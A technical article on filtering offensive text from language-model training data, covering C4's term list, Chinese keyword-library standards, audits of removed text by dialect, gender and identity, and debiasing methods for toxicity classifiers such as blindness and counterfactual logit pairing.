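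This is almost the reverse of a term list. When the researchers rated texts themselves, they disregarded slurs and offensive words so that the classifier would learn to detect prejudice rather than vocabulary. Their method also preserves more text than deletion does. But they had only about 15 hand-rated passages to compare with Llama 3.1's ratings, which is very few for nine languages and several centuries of writing. Rewriting also distorts the historical record, because a model trained on a detoxified newspaper from 1850 learns a false picture of what people wrote then.

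### Filtering in a 2026 report

Recent reports vary widely in how much they disclose. In 2025, the developers of Apertus stated the exact share of text they had removed in each language. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, is much less specific. Its one paragraph on removing harmful text before training mentions "automated filtering" of NSFW content and personal information. Reflection AI adds that it plans more tailored detection of individual harms.

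In its paragraph on NSFW filtering, Reflection AI does not say whether it used a term list, a website blocklist or a classifier, or how much text it removed. It also does not define NSFW, so a reader cannot tell whether a sex-education page would count. The same report describes the company's other filters in detail, giving the amount of text left after each step. Reflection AI started with 245 billion web pages. For general English pages, removing near-duplicates left 47 trillion tokens, fixed rules reduced this to 15 trillion, and a quality classifier reduced it to 6.7 trillion. The company could have published similar figures for NSFW text.

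Those other steps may also have affected how much offensive text remained. To test its quality classifier, Reflection AI put together a set of difficult documents, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. It evidently knew that such a classifier might judge a page by its subject. On the whole set, the classifier ranked a good document above a bad one about 91% of the time, compared with 65% and 52% for two widely used public classifiers. The company does not give a separate result for the taboo subjects, so the classifier could have been weak on those pages.

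In Reflection AI's own tests, the finished Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These results don't show what the NSFW filter contributed, because the company also trained the model extensively to refuse harmful requests. To measure the filter's effect, the company would have to train a second model on unfiltered data and compare the two.

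### Keyword lists in China's standards

Developers in China also have to consider official standards that call for term lists, which the standards refer to as keyword libraries. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. It covers companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and its requirements on keywords apply to both training data and prompts:

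- **Training data:** companies must use methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks to filter out all "illegal and unhealthy information".
- **Prompts:** companies must use keywords, classifiers and other means to check what users type. If someone enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day, the company must take measures such as suspending the service.

TC260 requires companies to have a comprehensive keyword library that covers 17 risks and to keep it up to date. Eight of the risks fall under the heading of socialist core values, including subversion, separatism and the promotion of violence or pornography, and the library should have at least 200 keywords for each. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, with a recommended minimum of 100 keywords each. These minimums add up to 2,500, but TC260 recommends a total of 10,000 or more. All these numbers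 are recommendations because TC260 uses "should" instead of "shall" for them, and it specifies that failing to follow a recommendation does not affect a company's overall result.

A library of this kind differs from the Shutterstock list in purpose as well as size. Pornography shares one of the 17 categories with violence, and much of the rest concerns politics. TC260 does not require companies to delete a page at the first match, as C4 does, so they can use keywords just to select pages for a classifier or a person to check. With 10,000 keywords, some of them presumably ordinary political terms, deleting every page with a match could remove a large part of the news.

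In 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on this document and also titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect on November 1 of that year. Companies must still filter all training data and check prompts, and if a model runs on a user's own device, they must also check its output with keyword libraries or similar technology. The figure of 10,000 now appears in an appendix on how to carry out an assessment, marked "for reference".

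The same two agencies issued a companion standard on training data, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), which took effect on the same day. It makes the keyword library compulsory for text. Developers must also build a text classifier and compile a library of "ambiguous relations", presumably to handle words with more than one meaning. If they use several languages, they must build separate tools, such as keyword libraries and classifiers, for each one. This would rule out the situation in mC4, where most languages had no list. The standard does not set a minimum number of keywords. An earlier draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), had a binding appendix that recommended 10,000 and made the minimums for each risk compulsory, but the agencies dropped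 the appendix from the final version.

Both 2025 standards include methods for checking the filtered data. In a manual check of at least 4,000 samples, at least 96% must be free of the listed risks, and in an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, at least 98% must be. Mendu and colleagues found that GPT-4o labelled 4.1% of unfiltered Common Crawl pages toxic, so by their definition of harm the raw archive would only just fail the manual check. It would probably fail by a wider margin under the Chinese standards, which also count political offences and breaches of copyright. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard for AI services, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they update their models.

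DeepSeek helped draft that standard, yet Stranisci and Hardmeier list its V3 model among those whose developers mention no filtering. V3 came out in December 2024, ten months after TC260 published its requirements. If DeepSeek followed them, it filtered its training data and left this out of its technical report. The training-data standard now requires developers to keep records of how they filter and what they do with the results. Assessors inspect these records, but developers do not have to publish them.

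## Audits of the text that filters remove

Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared AllenAI's two versions of C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and found that the term list removed about 30 million pages and left 365 million. They sorted a sample of the removed pages by topic, tested whether pages that mention certain groups were more likely to be removed, and estimated the dialect of each page. Later audits compare several filters on newer pages and count the people mentioned in the text that each filter removes.

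### Topics of the pages missing from C4

Dodge and colleagues drew 100,000 of the removed pages at random and used a program to group them into 50 clusters by vocabulary, giving more weight to words that few pages use. Only 16 of the clusters were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the pages. Other clusters covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The filter probably removed the pages on infant care because advice on breastfeeding uses words for parts of the body.

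The other 69% of the pages included clusters of hate speech. Each cluster also reflects only the general vocabulary of its pages, so a page in the gaming cluster could contain pornography, and a page in a sexual cluster could give advice on contraception. The 31% therefore describes the subjects of the removed pages, not the list's accuracy. The figure is still low for a list that consists mainly of sexual words, partly because C4 removes a page on any subject if it contains a single match.

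### Mentions of social groups

To find out whether the list removed some groups more than others, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each pattern they calculated its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with removal. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed a version of this measure for finding pairs of words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", that occur together more often than chance would produce. The formula is:

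PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here x means that a page contains the identity term, and y means that the list removes the page. If the two are unrelated, P(x, y) equals P(x) × P(y), and the PMI is log₂ 1, or zero. P(x, y) / P(x) is the removal rate among pages with the term, so the PMI also compares that rate with the overall one. The list removed 7.6% of all pages, so a PMI of 1 means that it removed about 15% of the pages with a given term, and a PMI of 2 means about 30%. The highest possible PMI is 3.7, which occurs when the list removes every page with the term.

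The words for sexual orientations ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") had the highest scores, above those for race and ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues chart the scores without giving exact values. The phrase "same-sex" probably contributes to the high scores. C4's program treats a hyphen as the edge of a word, so "same-sex marriage" contains a match for "sex", and several of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

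The comparison with race is less reliable because the patterns for race include "black" and "white", which also match text about black cars and white walls. These irrelevant matches would hide some of the effect on pages about Black people. "Lesbian" has less of this problem because it seldom means anything else.

A term can have a high PMI because it is common in pornography, so a high PMI does not show that the list removed pages by mistake. Dodge and colleagues therefore read a random sample of removed pages, apparently 50 for each of two words. They judged most pages in both samples to be sexual or offensive, but they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive. With samples this small, the true figures could plausibly be from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay", so the difference between the two words may be due to chance.

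### Dialects of English in C4

The third test concerned dialect, especially African American English. Dodge and colleagues used a detector that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, combining the tweets' locations with US census data on race and ethnicity. It gives the probability that a text belongs to each of four categories, and they assigned each page to the most probable one. They did not try to work out who had written each page, because they considered that infeasible and ethically questionable.

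| Dialect category | Share of pages removed by the list | Share of C4 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Suppose a crawl has 100 pages of African American English and 10,000 pages of White-aligned English. The list removes 42% of the first group and 6.2% of the second, leaving 58 and 9,380 pages. The crawl had one page of African American English for every 100 White-aligned pages, and the filtered text has one for every 162. Whatever the starting mix, the filter multiplies the ratio of African American to White-aligned English by (1 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.062), or about 0.62.

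The figures in the table imply that African American English made up about 0.11% of the pages before the list removed any. The share was already tiny, so most of the shortage must have other causes, such as who writes web pages, which pages the crawler finds, C4's other cleaning steps, and a detector that fails to recognise the dialect. Other corpora have the same shortage. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research that put the dialect's share of major datasets at between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents and found that both quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately.

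The detector is the weakest part of this test. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) applies the same detector to tweets, the kind of text it was trained on. Web pages are longer and usually more formal, so its accuracy on them is uncertain. The detector would probably label an African American journalist's article in standard English as White-aligned, so the removal rates describe writing style rather than the writers' race.

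The detector may also rely on words that are on the list. The Shutterstock list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. If the detector counts that word as a sign of African American English, the word can both put a page in that category and cause its removal. The list would still have removed those pages, but the 42% figure would overstate the risk to pages in the dialect that do not use the word.

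The published rates also don't quite match the corpus. Because nearly every page is in the White-aligned category, the rates imply that the list removed about 6.3% of all pages, not 7.6%. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between 42% and 6.2%.

### Seven filters and the people they remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how filters affect mentions of named people rather than identity terms. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They used a program to pick out people's names and link them to Wikidata, a public database that records details such as gender, birthplace and occupation. They then divided the mentions by gender and by origin ("Western" or "post-colonial"). The samples averaged about 128,000 mentions each. Two thirds of the mentions were of Western men, and only 21% were of women.

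They ran seven filters on this text: two term lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. One of the term lists was a version of Hatebase that Davidson and colleagues had refined. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
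| Hatebase list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The rates for the lists are lower than C4's rule would produce, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentence containing a listed word, not the whole page. The Perspective rates are low partly because the threshold for removing a sentence was a score of 0.8. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, so the difference between 0.11% and 0.13% means little.

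Under all five filters for offensive text, women lost at least as large a share of their mentions as men of the same origin. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters systematically make women more underrepresented. But the overall effect is small. Even the Shutterstock list, which has the largest gap in percentage points, lowers women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%.

The two lists also matched different terms. The five most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". For Hatebase they were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". These matches fit the pattern in the table, where Hatebase removed more mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender, and the Shutterstock list removed fewer.

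Several of these matches have little to do with abuse. The word "slave" appears in histories of slavery, and "married to" appears in ordinary biographies. Every sentence in the test mentions a person, so many of the matches for "dick" were probably men named Dick. That would have raised the removal rate for men, so the gap between men and women in sexual text may be wider than the gap in overall removal rates.

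### The role of occupation

Stranisci and Hardmeier also looked up the occupations of the people in the removed sentences. Men's occupations were much the same as in the text as a whole, mainly actor, writer and politician. For Western women, the most frequently removed occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common occupations overall. For post-colonial women, "model" was among the five most removed occupations but not among the five most common.

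Some of the gender gap therefore comes from pornography that names its female performers. A small amount of it could produce the whole gap for Western women under the Shutterstock list. If the list removed 90% of the sentences naming performers and 2.3% of other mentions of Western women (the rate for Western men), performers would need to make up only about 2% of the mentions to raise the overall rate to 4.2%.

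If a developer wants to exclude pornography, the filter is supposed to remove these sentences, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that the effect is not necessarily negative. It would be more worrying if the list removed sentences about female politicians more often than sentences about male politicians. Stranisci and Hardmeier report which occupations are removed most often but not the removal rate within each one, so their results cannot distinguish between these two explanations of the gap.

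### Why quality filters keep toxic text

Stranisci and Hardmeier built the two quality filters by imitating the method used to filter GPT-3's training data. They trained one classifier to distinguish Wikipedia articles from random web pages, and another to do the same for OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. Each filter removed documents that differed too much from its examples of good writing.

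The Wikipedia and OpenWebText filters both removed sentences flagged by the lists or toxicity classifiers less often than other sentences. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but over 90% of the flagged ones, and the OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones. If quality had nothing to do with toxicity, each filter would have kept flagged sentences at about the same rate as all sentences.

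A likely reason is that a classifier of this kind gives high scores to text that resembles an encyclopedia or a popular article, and an offensive article can be fluent and well organised. It scores product listings and scraps of website menus much lower than a hostile opinion piece. The flagged sentences also include false matches. A history of slavery contains words from Hatebase, but a quality filter would probably keep it because it closely resembles Wikipedia.

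The quality filters also removed more mentions of men than of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier warn against interpreting this as a side effect of harm detection, since the filters are poor at finding toxic text.

A page's topic may better explain why filters remove it. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. None of the filters was designed to find toxic text. Several quality filters selected pages largely by topic. Those trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia favoured news sites, while the sites of estate agents and home inspectors often scored poorly. Some language filters also tended to reject English pages from Asia, partly because many of those pages contain a second language. Lucy and colleagues did not study race or gender, which few owners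 state. They add that removal does not always harm the people concerned, since some would prefer to keep their writing out of a training corpus.

### Transgender people and women in flagged text

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) counted words for groups as well as named people. They ran four filters and three guardrails on sentences from a sample of Common Crawl pages. Guardrails are models that check what users type and what a chatbot writes, and block anything they classify as unsafe. The filters were the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier built from posts in banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge.

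| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

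Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The Shutterstock list therefore flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people in that sample, not 76.8% of all sentences about transgender people.

Rates of this kind can differ between groups even when a filter treats the groups identically. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a list flags 20 sentences about each. Other filters flag 5 more sentences about the first group and 20 more about the second. The list then accounts for 20 of the 25 flagged sentences (80%) about the first group and 20 of the 40 (50%) about the second, although it flags 2% of all sentences about each group.

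The table therefore cannot show how much text about transgender people or women the filters remove from the web, or whether they remove a larger share of it than of text about other people. It shows that flagged sentences about these groups are more likely than other flagged sentences to contain words from the Shutterstock list, most of which are sexual. The earlier audit by Stranisci and Hardmeier is better evidence on women because its percentages cover all the mentions in the sample.

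The guardrails' results are not independent confirmation either. Their rates come from the same flagged sentences, and they agreed with the Shutterstock list more than with any other filter. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.50 between the list and each of MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 between the list and Llama-Guard. Guardrails that flag sexual text will flag more sentences in the groups where the list found more sexual words.

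The most extreme result concerns Central America. Among flagged sentences that mention the region or its people, the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3%, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Rates this close to 100% suggest that many of the sentences came from one kind of page, perhaps repetitive pornographic spam, so it would be risky to use them to judge how filters treat ordinary writing about the region.

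Stranisci and colleagues also checked for harmful text that the filters had missed by running the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. MD-Judge classified 2,948 of these, about 1.1%, as toxic or as misrepresenting a group. Llama-Guard mostly flagged copyright and privacy problems, which filters for offensive text are not designed to detect.

### Would people keep the flagged text?

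Stranisci and colleagues asked two annotators to read 500 of the sentences and decide whether they would remove each one. They could also describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails had flagged. They would have kept, for example, a description of two film characters, one of them a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

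The researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the sample was not representative of flagged text. These sentences are probably harder to judge than those that every system flags. Suppose annotators would keep 95% of disputed sentences and 30% of undisputed ones. They would keep 88.5% of a sample in which 90% of the sentences were disputed, but only 62.5% if half were. The published figure is therefore likely to overstate how often filters remove text that people would keep.

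Two annotators are also very few for such a subjective task. Both were linguistics students working as interns on the project. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but they usually chose to keep the text, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46.

Some of the annotators' reasons for keeping text would not persuade most developers. They recommended keeping an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, which the guardrails had flagged, because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. A developer would probably remove it as spam. Other reasons are stronger. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which the annotators wanted to keep because people with warts could need the information. They cited practical usefulness for 76 sentences, more than any other reason for keeping or removing text.

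### The argument that lists erase reclaimed speech

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that C4's term list excludes text by people who are already underrepresented online. Internet access is uneven, harassment drives some groups away from large sites, and crawlers are less likely to find the smaller sites where they gather instead. A term list then removes part of what remains. Their example is "twink", a slang term for a slim young gay man. They argue that removing pages that contain it reduces the influence of sites built by and for LGBTQ people, and that the corpus then lacks text that reclaims slurs or describes underrepresented groups positively. An essay in Startwords, a Princeton digital humanities publication, adds that the list removes discussions of the listed words, including criticism of them.

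One reply is that much of the removed text is pornography or abuse about the same groups, so removing it may improve how a corpus represents them. Bender, Gebru and colleagues concede that the list may remove pornography, with its stereotypes, and some hate speech. The C4 audit found that 78% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" were sexual or offensive, which supports the reply.

Suppose the list removed 30 of every 100 pages mentioning "lesbian" (an invented rate), and about 7 of those 30 were inoffensive. If the 70 remaining pages were all inoffensive, the list would have removed 7 of 77 inoffensive pages, or 9%, and all 23 offensive ones. The corpus would have somewhat less text about lesbians, but none of it would be pornographic or abusive. In reality some offensive pages would survive, so the improvement would be smaller.

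The reply is weaker for reclaimed slurs. If a slur is on the list, C4's program removes nearly every page containing it, whether the use is friendly or hostile. The remaining text has almost no examples of the word, so a model trained only on C4 would have little chance to learn that some people use it without hostility. The argument about erasure is therefore more convincing for listed words than for words such as "gay", which still appear on many of the remaining pages.

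### Dialect bias in classifiers

A developer who replaces a list with a toxicity classifier may still remove too much text in African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation systems, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets correlated with features of African American English. Classifiers trained on these datasets learned the correlation and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect.

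Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and found the same kind of bias with all five. Some of it may come from the annotators. According to the 2026 review, those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

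Newer tests suggest that the problem persists. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested Perspective and other tools on YouTube and Twitter text and on spoken interviews, and found that most were still biased against African American English expressions. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, gave text in the dialect average scores 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate" as text in standard American English. A filter that removes everything above a fixed score can therefore remove more of the text in the dialect, and the size of the gap depends on the threshold.

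These results do not show whether a list or a classifier is worse, because the studies used different kinds of text. In the C4 audit, which used an uncertain dialect detector on web pages, the list removed pages in African American English almost seven times as often as pages in White-aligned English. Sap and colleagues found a ratio of at most two for classifiers, using tweets. A fair comparison would run both kinds of filter on the same pages.

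Classifiers have one advantage over term lists because developers can retrain them. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect hate speech while discouraging it from relying on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced the number of harmless texts in African American English that it flagged, with little effect on its overall accuracy. Developers can't correct a term list in the same way, because if they delete a reclaimed slur from it, the filter keeps hostile uses of the word as well as friendly ones.

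Dialect bias would remain elsewhere in the training process even if it were removed from the filter. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training so that it learns to give better ones. The reward models often scored text in White mainstream English higher than text in African American English, and their scores matched human preferences less closely for text in African American English.

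### From the corpus to the model

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using term lists on web text, partly because they expect models trained on the filtered corpus to perform poorly on text by and about minorities. They did not test this prediction by training models with and without the list. Audits measure what is in a corpus, but a model's behaviour also depends on its size, other training data and any post-training.

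The list had one direct effect on T5, the model that Google built with C4. T5 splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 entries, which Google compiled mostly from the filtered English corpus. As a result, the vocabulary has no entry for "sex", and T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex". A model can learn what two pieces mean together, so this alone does not show that T5 handles the word badly.

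A model's biases are much harder to trace back to its corpus. In the same audit, Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a version of T5 further trained to answer questions, with questions that gave no basis for an answer, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. UnifiedQA associated "Jewish" with the more favourable answer 67.1% of the time and "Arab" only 37.0% of the time. In C4, paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" also had a larger share of positive words (73.2%) than paragraphs mentioning "Arab" (65.7%). Both results were more favourable to "Jewish", but Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show a causal link between them. UnifiedQA's later training could also have contributed.

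Removal rates don't show whether enough text remains for a model to learn a dialect. After filtering, C4 still has roughly 250,000 pages that the detector classed as African American English. That might be enough, in which case losing 42% of the original pages would do little harm, or it might be far too few. Developers also combine corpora, as DeepMind did for Gopher, so a model may learn from one source what a filter removed from another.

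## Masking words instead of removing text

Masking hides chosen words from a model and keeps the text around them, so a developer doesn't have to discard a whole page because of one word. Researchers use "masking" to mean three different practices. The table shows what each does to the sentence "My gay neighbour called the parking rules crap and moved out."

| Practice | What the model trains on | Purpose |
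|---|---|---|
| Placeholder for identity terms | "My GROUP neighbour called the parking rules crap and moved out." | Stop a toxicity classifier from treating a group's name as a sign of abuse |
| Placeholder or asterisks for offensive words | "My gay neighbour called the parking rules \*\*\*\* and moved out." | Keep a language model from seeing the word |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence, but training skips the prediction of "crap" | Let a language model read the word without learning to write it |

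Developers use identity placeholders mainly to train toxicity classifiers. If they filter a corpus with such a classifier, the placeholders appear only in the classifier's copy of the text, and the language model still trains on the original words. Starring out words and loss masking, by contrast, change what the language model learns.

### How a group's name becomes a sign of abuse

According to Dixon, Li and colleagues' *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Jigsaw's early classifier rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because of its training data. Their dataset contained 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled toxic or harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

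About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, then roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 6% of those containing "heterosexual". A classifier that treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity is therefore right more often than wrong on this data. It also sees too few harmless uses of the word to learn to recognize them.

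Dixon and colleagues added harmless text instead of hiding the word. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the worst-affected terms, and matched them to the comments by length because toxic comments tend to be short. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I hate all" followed by a group's name. The AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946, so the gain came from the choice of passages, not the extra text.

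Rebalancing can also make a classifier flag more harmless text. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, used comments from Civil Comments, a defunct commenting platform, where 14.9% of the comments that mentioned a group were toxic, against 6.8% of the others. They built a new training set in which half the comments that mentioned a group were toxic, and so were half of the others. With their simplest classifier, the ratio between the false positive rates for the two kinds of comment improved, but the rate rose from 3% to 10% for comments that mention a group and from 1% to 6% for the others. This is probably because half of the new training set was toxic, compared with about 8% of the original. Dixon and colleagues avoided the problem by adding only harmless passages.

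### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, measured how much a toxicity score changes when only the group changes. Their ordinary classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Let f(x) be the score for a comment x, and let Φ(x) be the set of comments made by swapping an identity term in x for another. The gap for x is:

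gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)

The classifier also gave 0.28 to "Some people are Jewish" and 0.46 to "Some people are Muslim". If these four groups were the only ones, the gap for the sentence about gay people would be (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52) / 3, or about 0.73.

Garg and colleagues trained their classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They had a list of 50 identity terms, of which they used 35 in training and kept the rest to see whether a remedy also helped with groups it had not covered. They compared three remedies:

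- Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. The classifier can tell that a comment names a group but not which group.
- Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped and the labels unchanged.
- Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the classifier for scoring a comment and its swapped copy differently.

Logit pairing works by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

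Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

Here J is the ordinary penalty for scoring comment x wrongly, given its label y. The logit g(x) is the classifier's raw score before it becomes a probability, and E is the average over the swapped copies. λ weights agreement against accuracy, so λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

The table shows the average gap on short comments from a different forum.

| Method | Harmless comments, training terms | Harmless comments, new terms | Toxic comments, training terms |
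|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

Blindness had no gap on the training terms because swapping one for another doesn't change the classifier's input. Strong logit pairing nearly eliminated the gap, while augmentation reduced it only a little. None of the methods had much effect on new terms, so their benefit is mostly limited to the terms on their lists. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

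Equal scores can still be wrong. Under blindness, the sentences about gay, straight, Jewish and Muslim people all scored 0.61. The classifier had learned to associate the placeholder with the abuse aimed at every group on the list, and the placeholder scored 0.54 even on its own. Logit pairing with λ = 5 gave the sentence about Jewish people 0.13 and the other three 0.14. A corpus filter that used the blind classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would remove all four sentences, although they are harmless. The gap does not detect this problem, because a classifier that gave every comment the same score would have a gap of zero.

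### When the group's name matters

"That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, unlike "That's so straight". Blindness turns both into "That's so GROUP", so the classifier gives them the same score and misjudges one of them. Logit pairing has nearly the same problem. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, but with λ = 1 the gap on toxic comments still fell to 0.029. With stronger pairing, they found that the classifier represented all the identity terms almost identically.

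They also counted the errors on toxic comments that contained an identity term. With λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 comments that the ordinarily trained classifier caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one missed. In 27 of the 83, substituting a different group's name would have changed whether the comment was toxic. In the other 56 it would not have, so ignoring identity terms also seems to reduce accuracy somewhat where the choice of group makes no difference.

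A fair classifier should treat "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" alike, but blindness hides only the first word of each. The classifier can still infer the group from "church" or "temple". If "temple" were common in abusive comments, the classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of toxicity in place of "Jews".

Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, object to the whole approach, arguing that an identity term is sometimes essential evidence. They suggest considering how subjective a comment is, because abuse of a group usually expresses feelings rather than facts. Their classifier combines the presence of an identity term with an automatic subjectivity score. Its F1, a measure that accounts for both missed toxic comments and false alarms, was up to 2.43% better than that of an ordinary classifier based on the language model BERT, and up to 1.91% better than that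 of a classifier trained to give the same answer whether or not it can see the identity term. These gains are modest, and the method has an obvious weakness, since a hateful claim that imitates a crime statistic would probably get a low subjectivity score.

### Training on text that mentions no groups

A more drastic remedy is to leave out every comment about an identity group. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, trained one BERT classifier on 360,975 "identity-free" comments and another on the same number of mixed comments. The identity-free classifier did slightly better overall, with an AUC of 0.973 against 0.970. But its AUC was lower on comments about gay people (0.817 against 0.861) and on comments about Black people (0.837 against 0.866). It did no better on any of the nine groups, so Bikkanur and Zorian conclude that a classifier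 needs to see text about groups, including abuse.

Two further measures complicate this conclusion:

| Comparison, for gay people | Mixed | Identity-free |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments about the group against toxic comments about other things | 0.870 | 0.944 |
| Toxic comments about the group against harmless comments about other things | 0.973 | 0.927 |

The identity-free classifier was less likely to mistake harmless comments about gay people for abuse, but more likely to miss real abuse of them. A forum moderator could reasonably consider it worse, while a developer who mainly wants to avoid deleting harmless pages about gay people might prefer it.

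Bikkanur and Zorian partly blame the balance of the training data, but the two sets were similarly balanced. The identity-free data had 13 harmless comments for each toxic one, and the mixed data had between 11 and 12 by their own counts. The ratio of 5 that they report for the mixed data covers only comments about groups. The more likely cause is that the identity-free classifier's training data contained no attacks on groups.

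### Finding the words a classifier relies on

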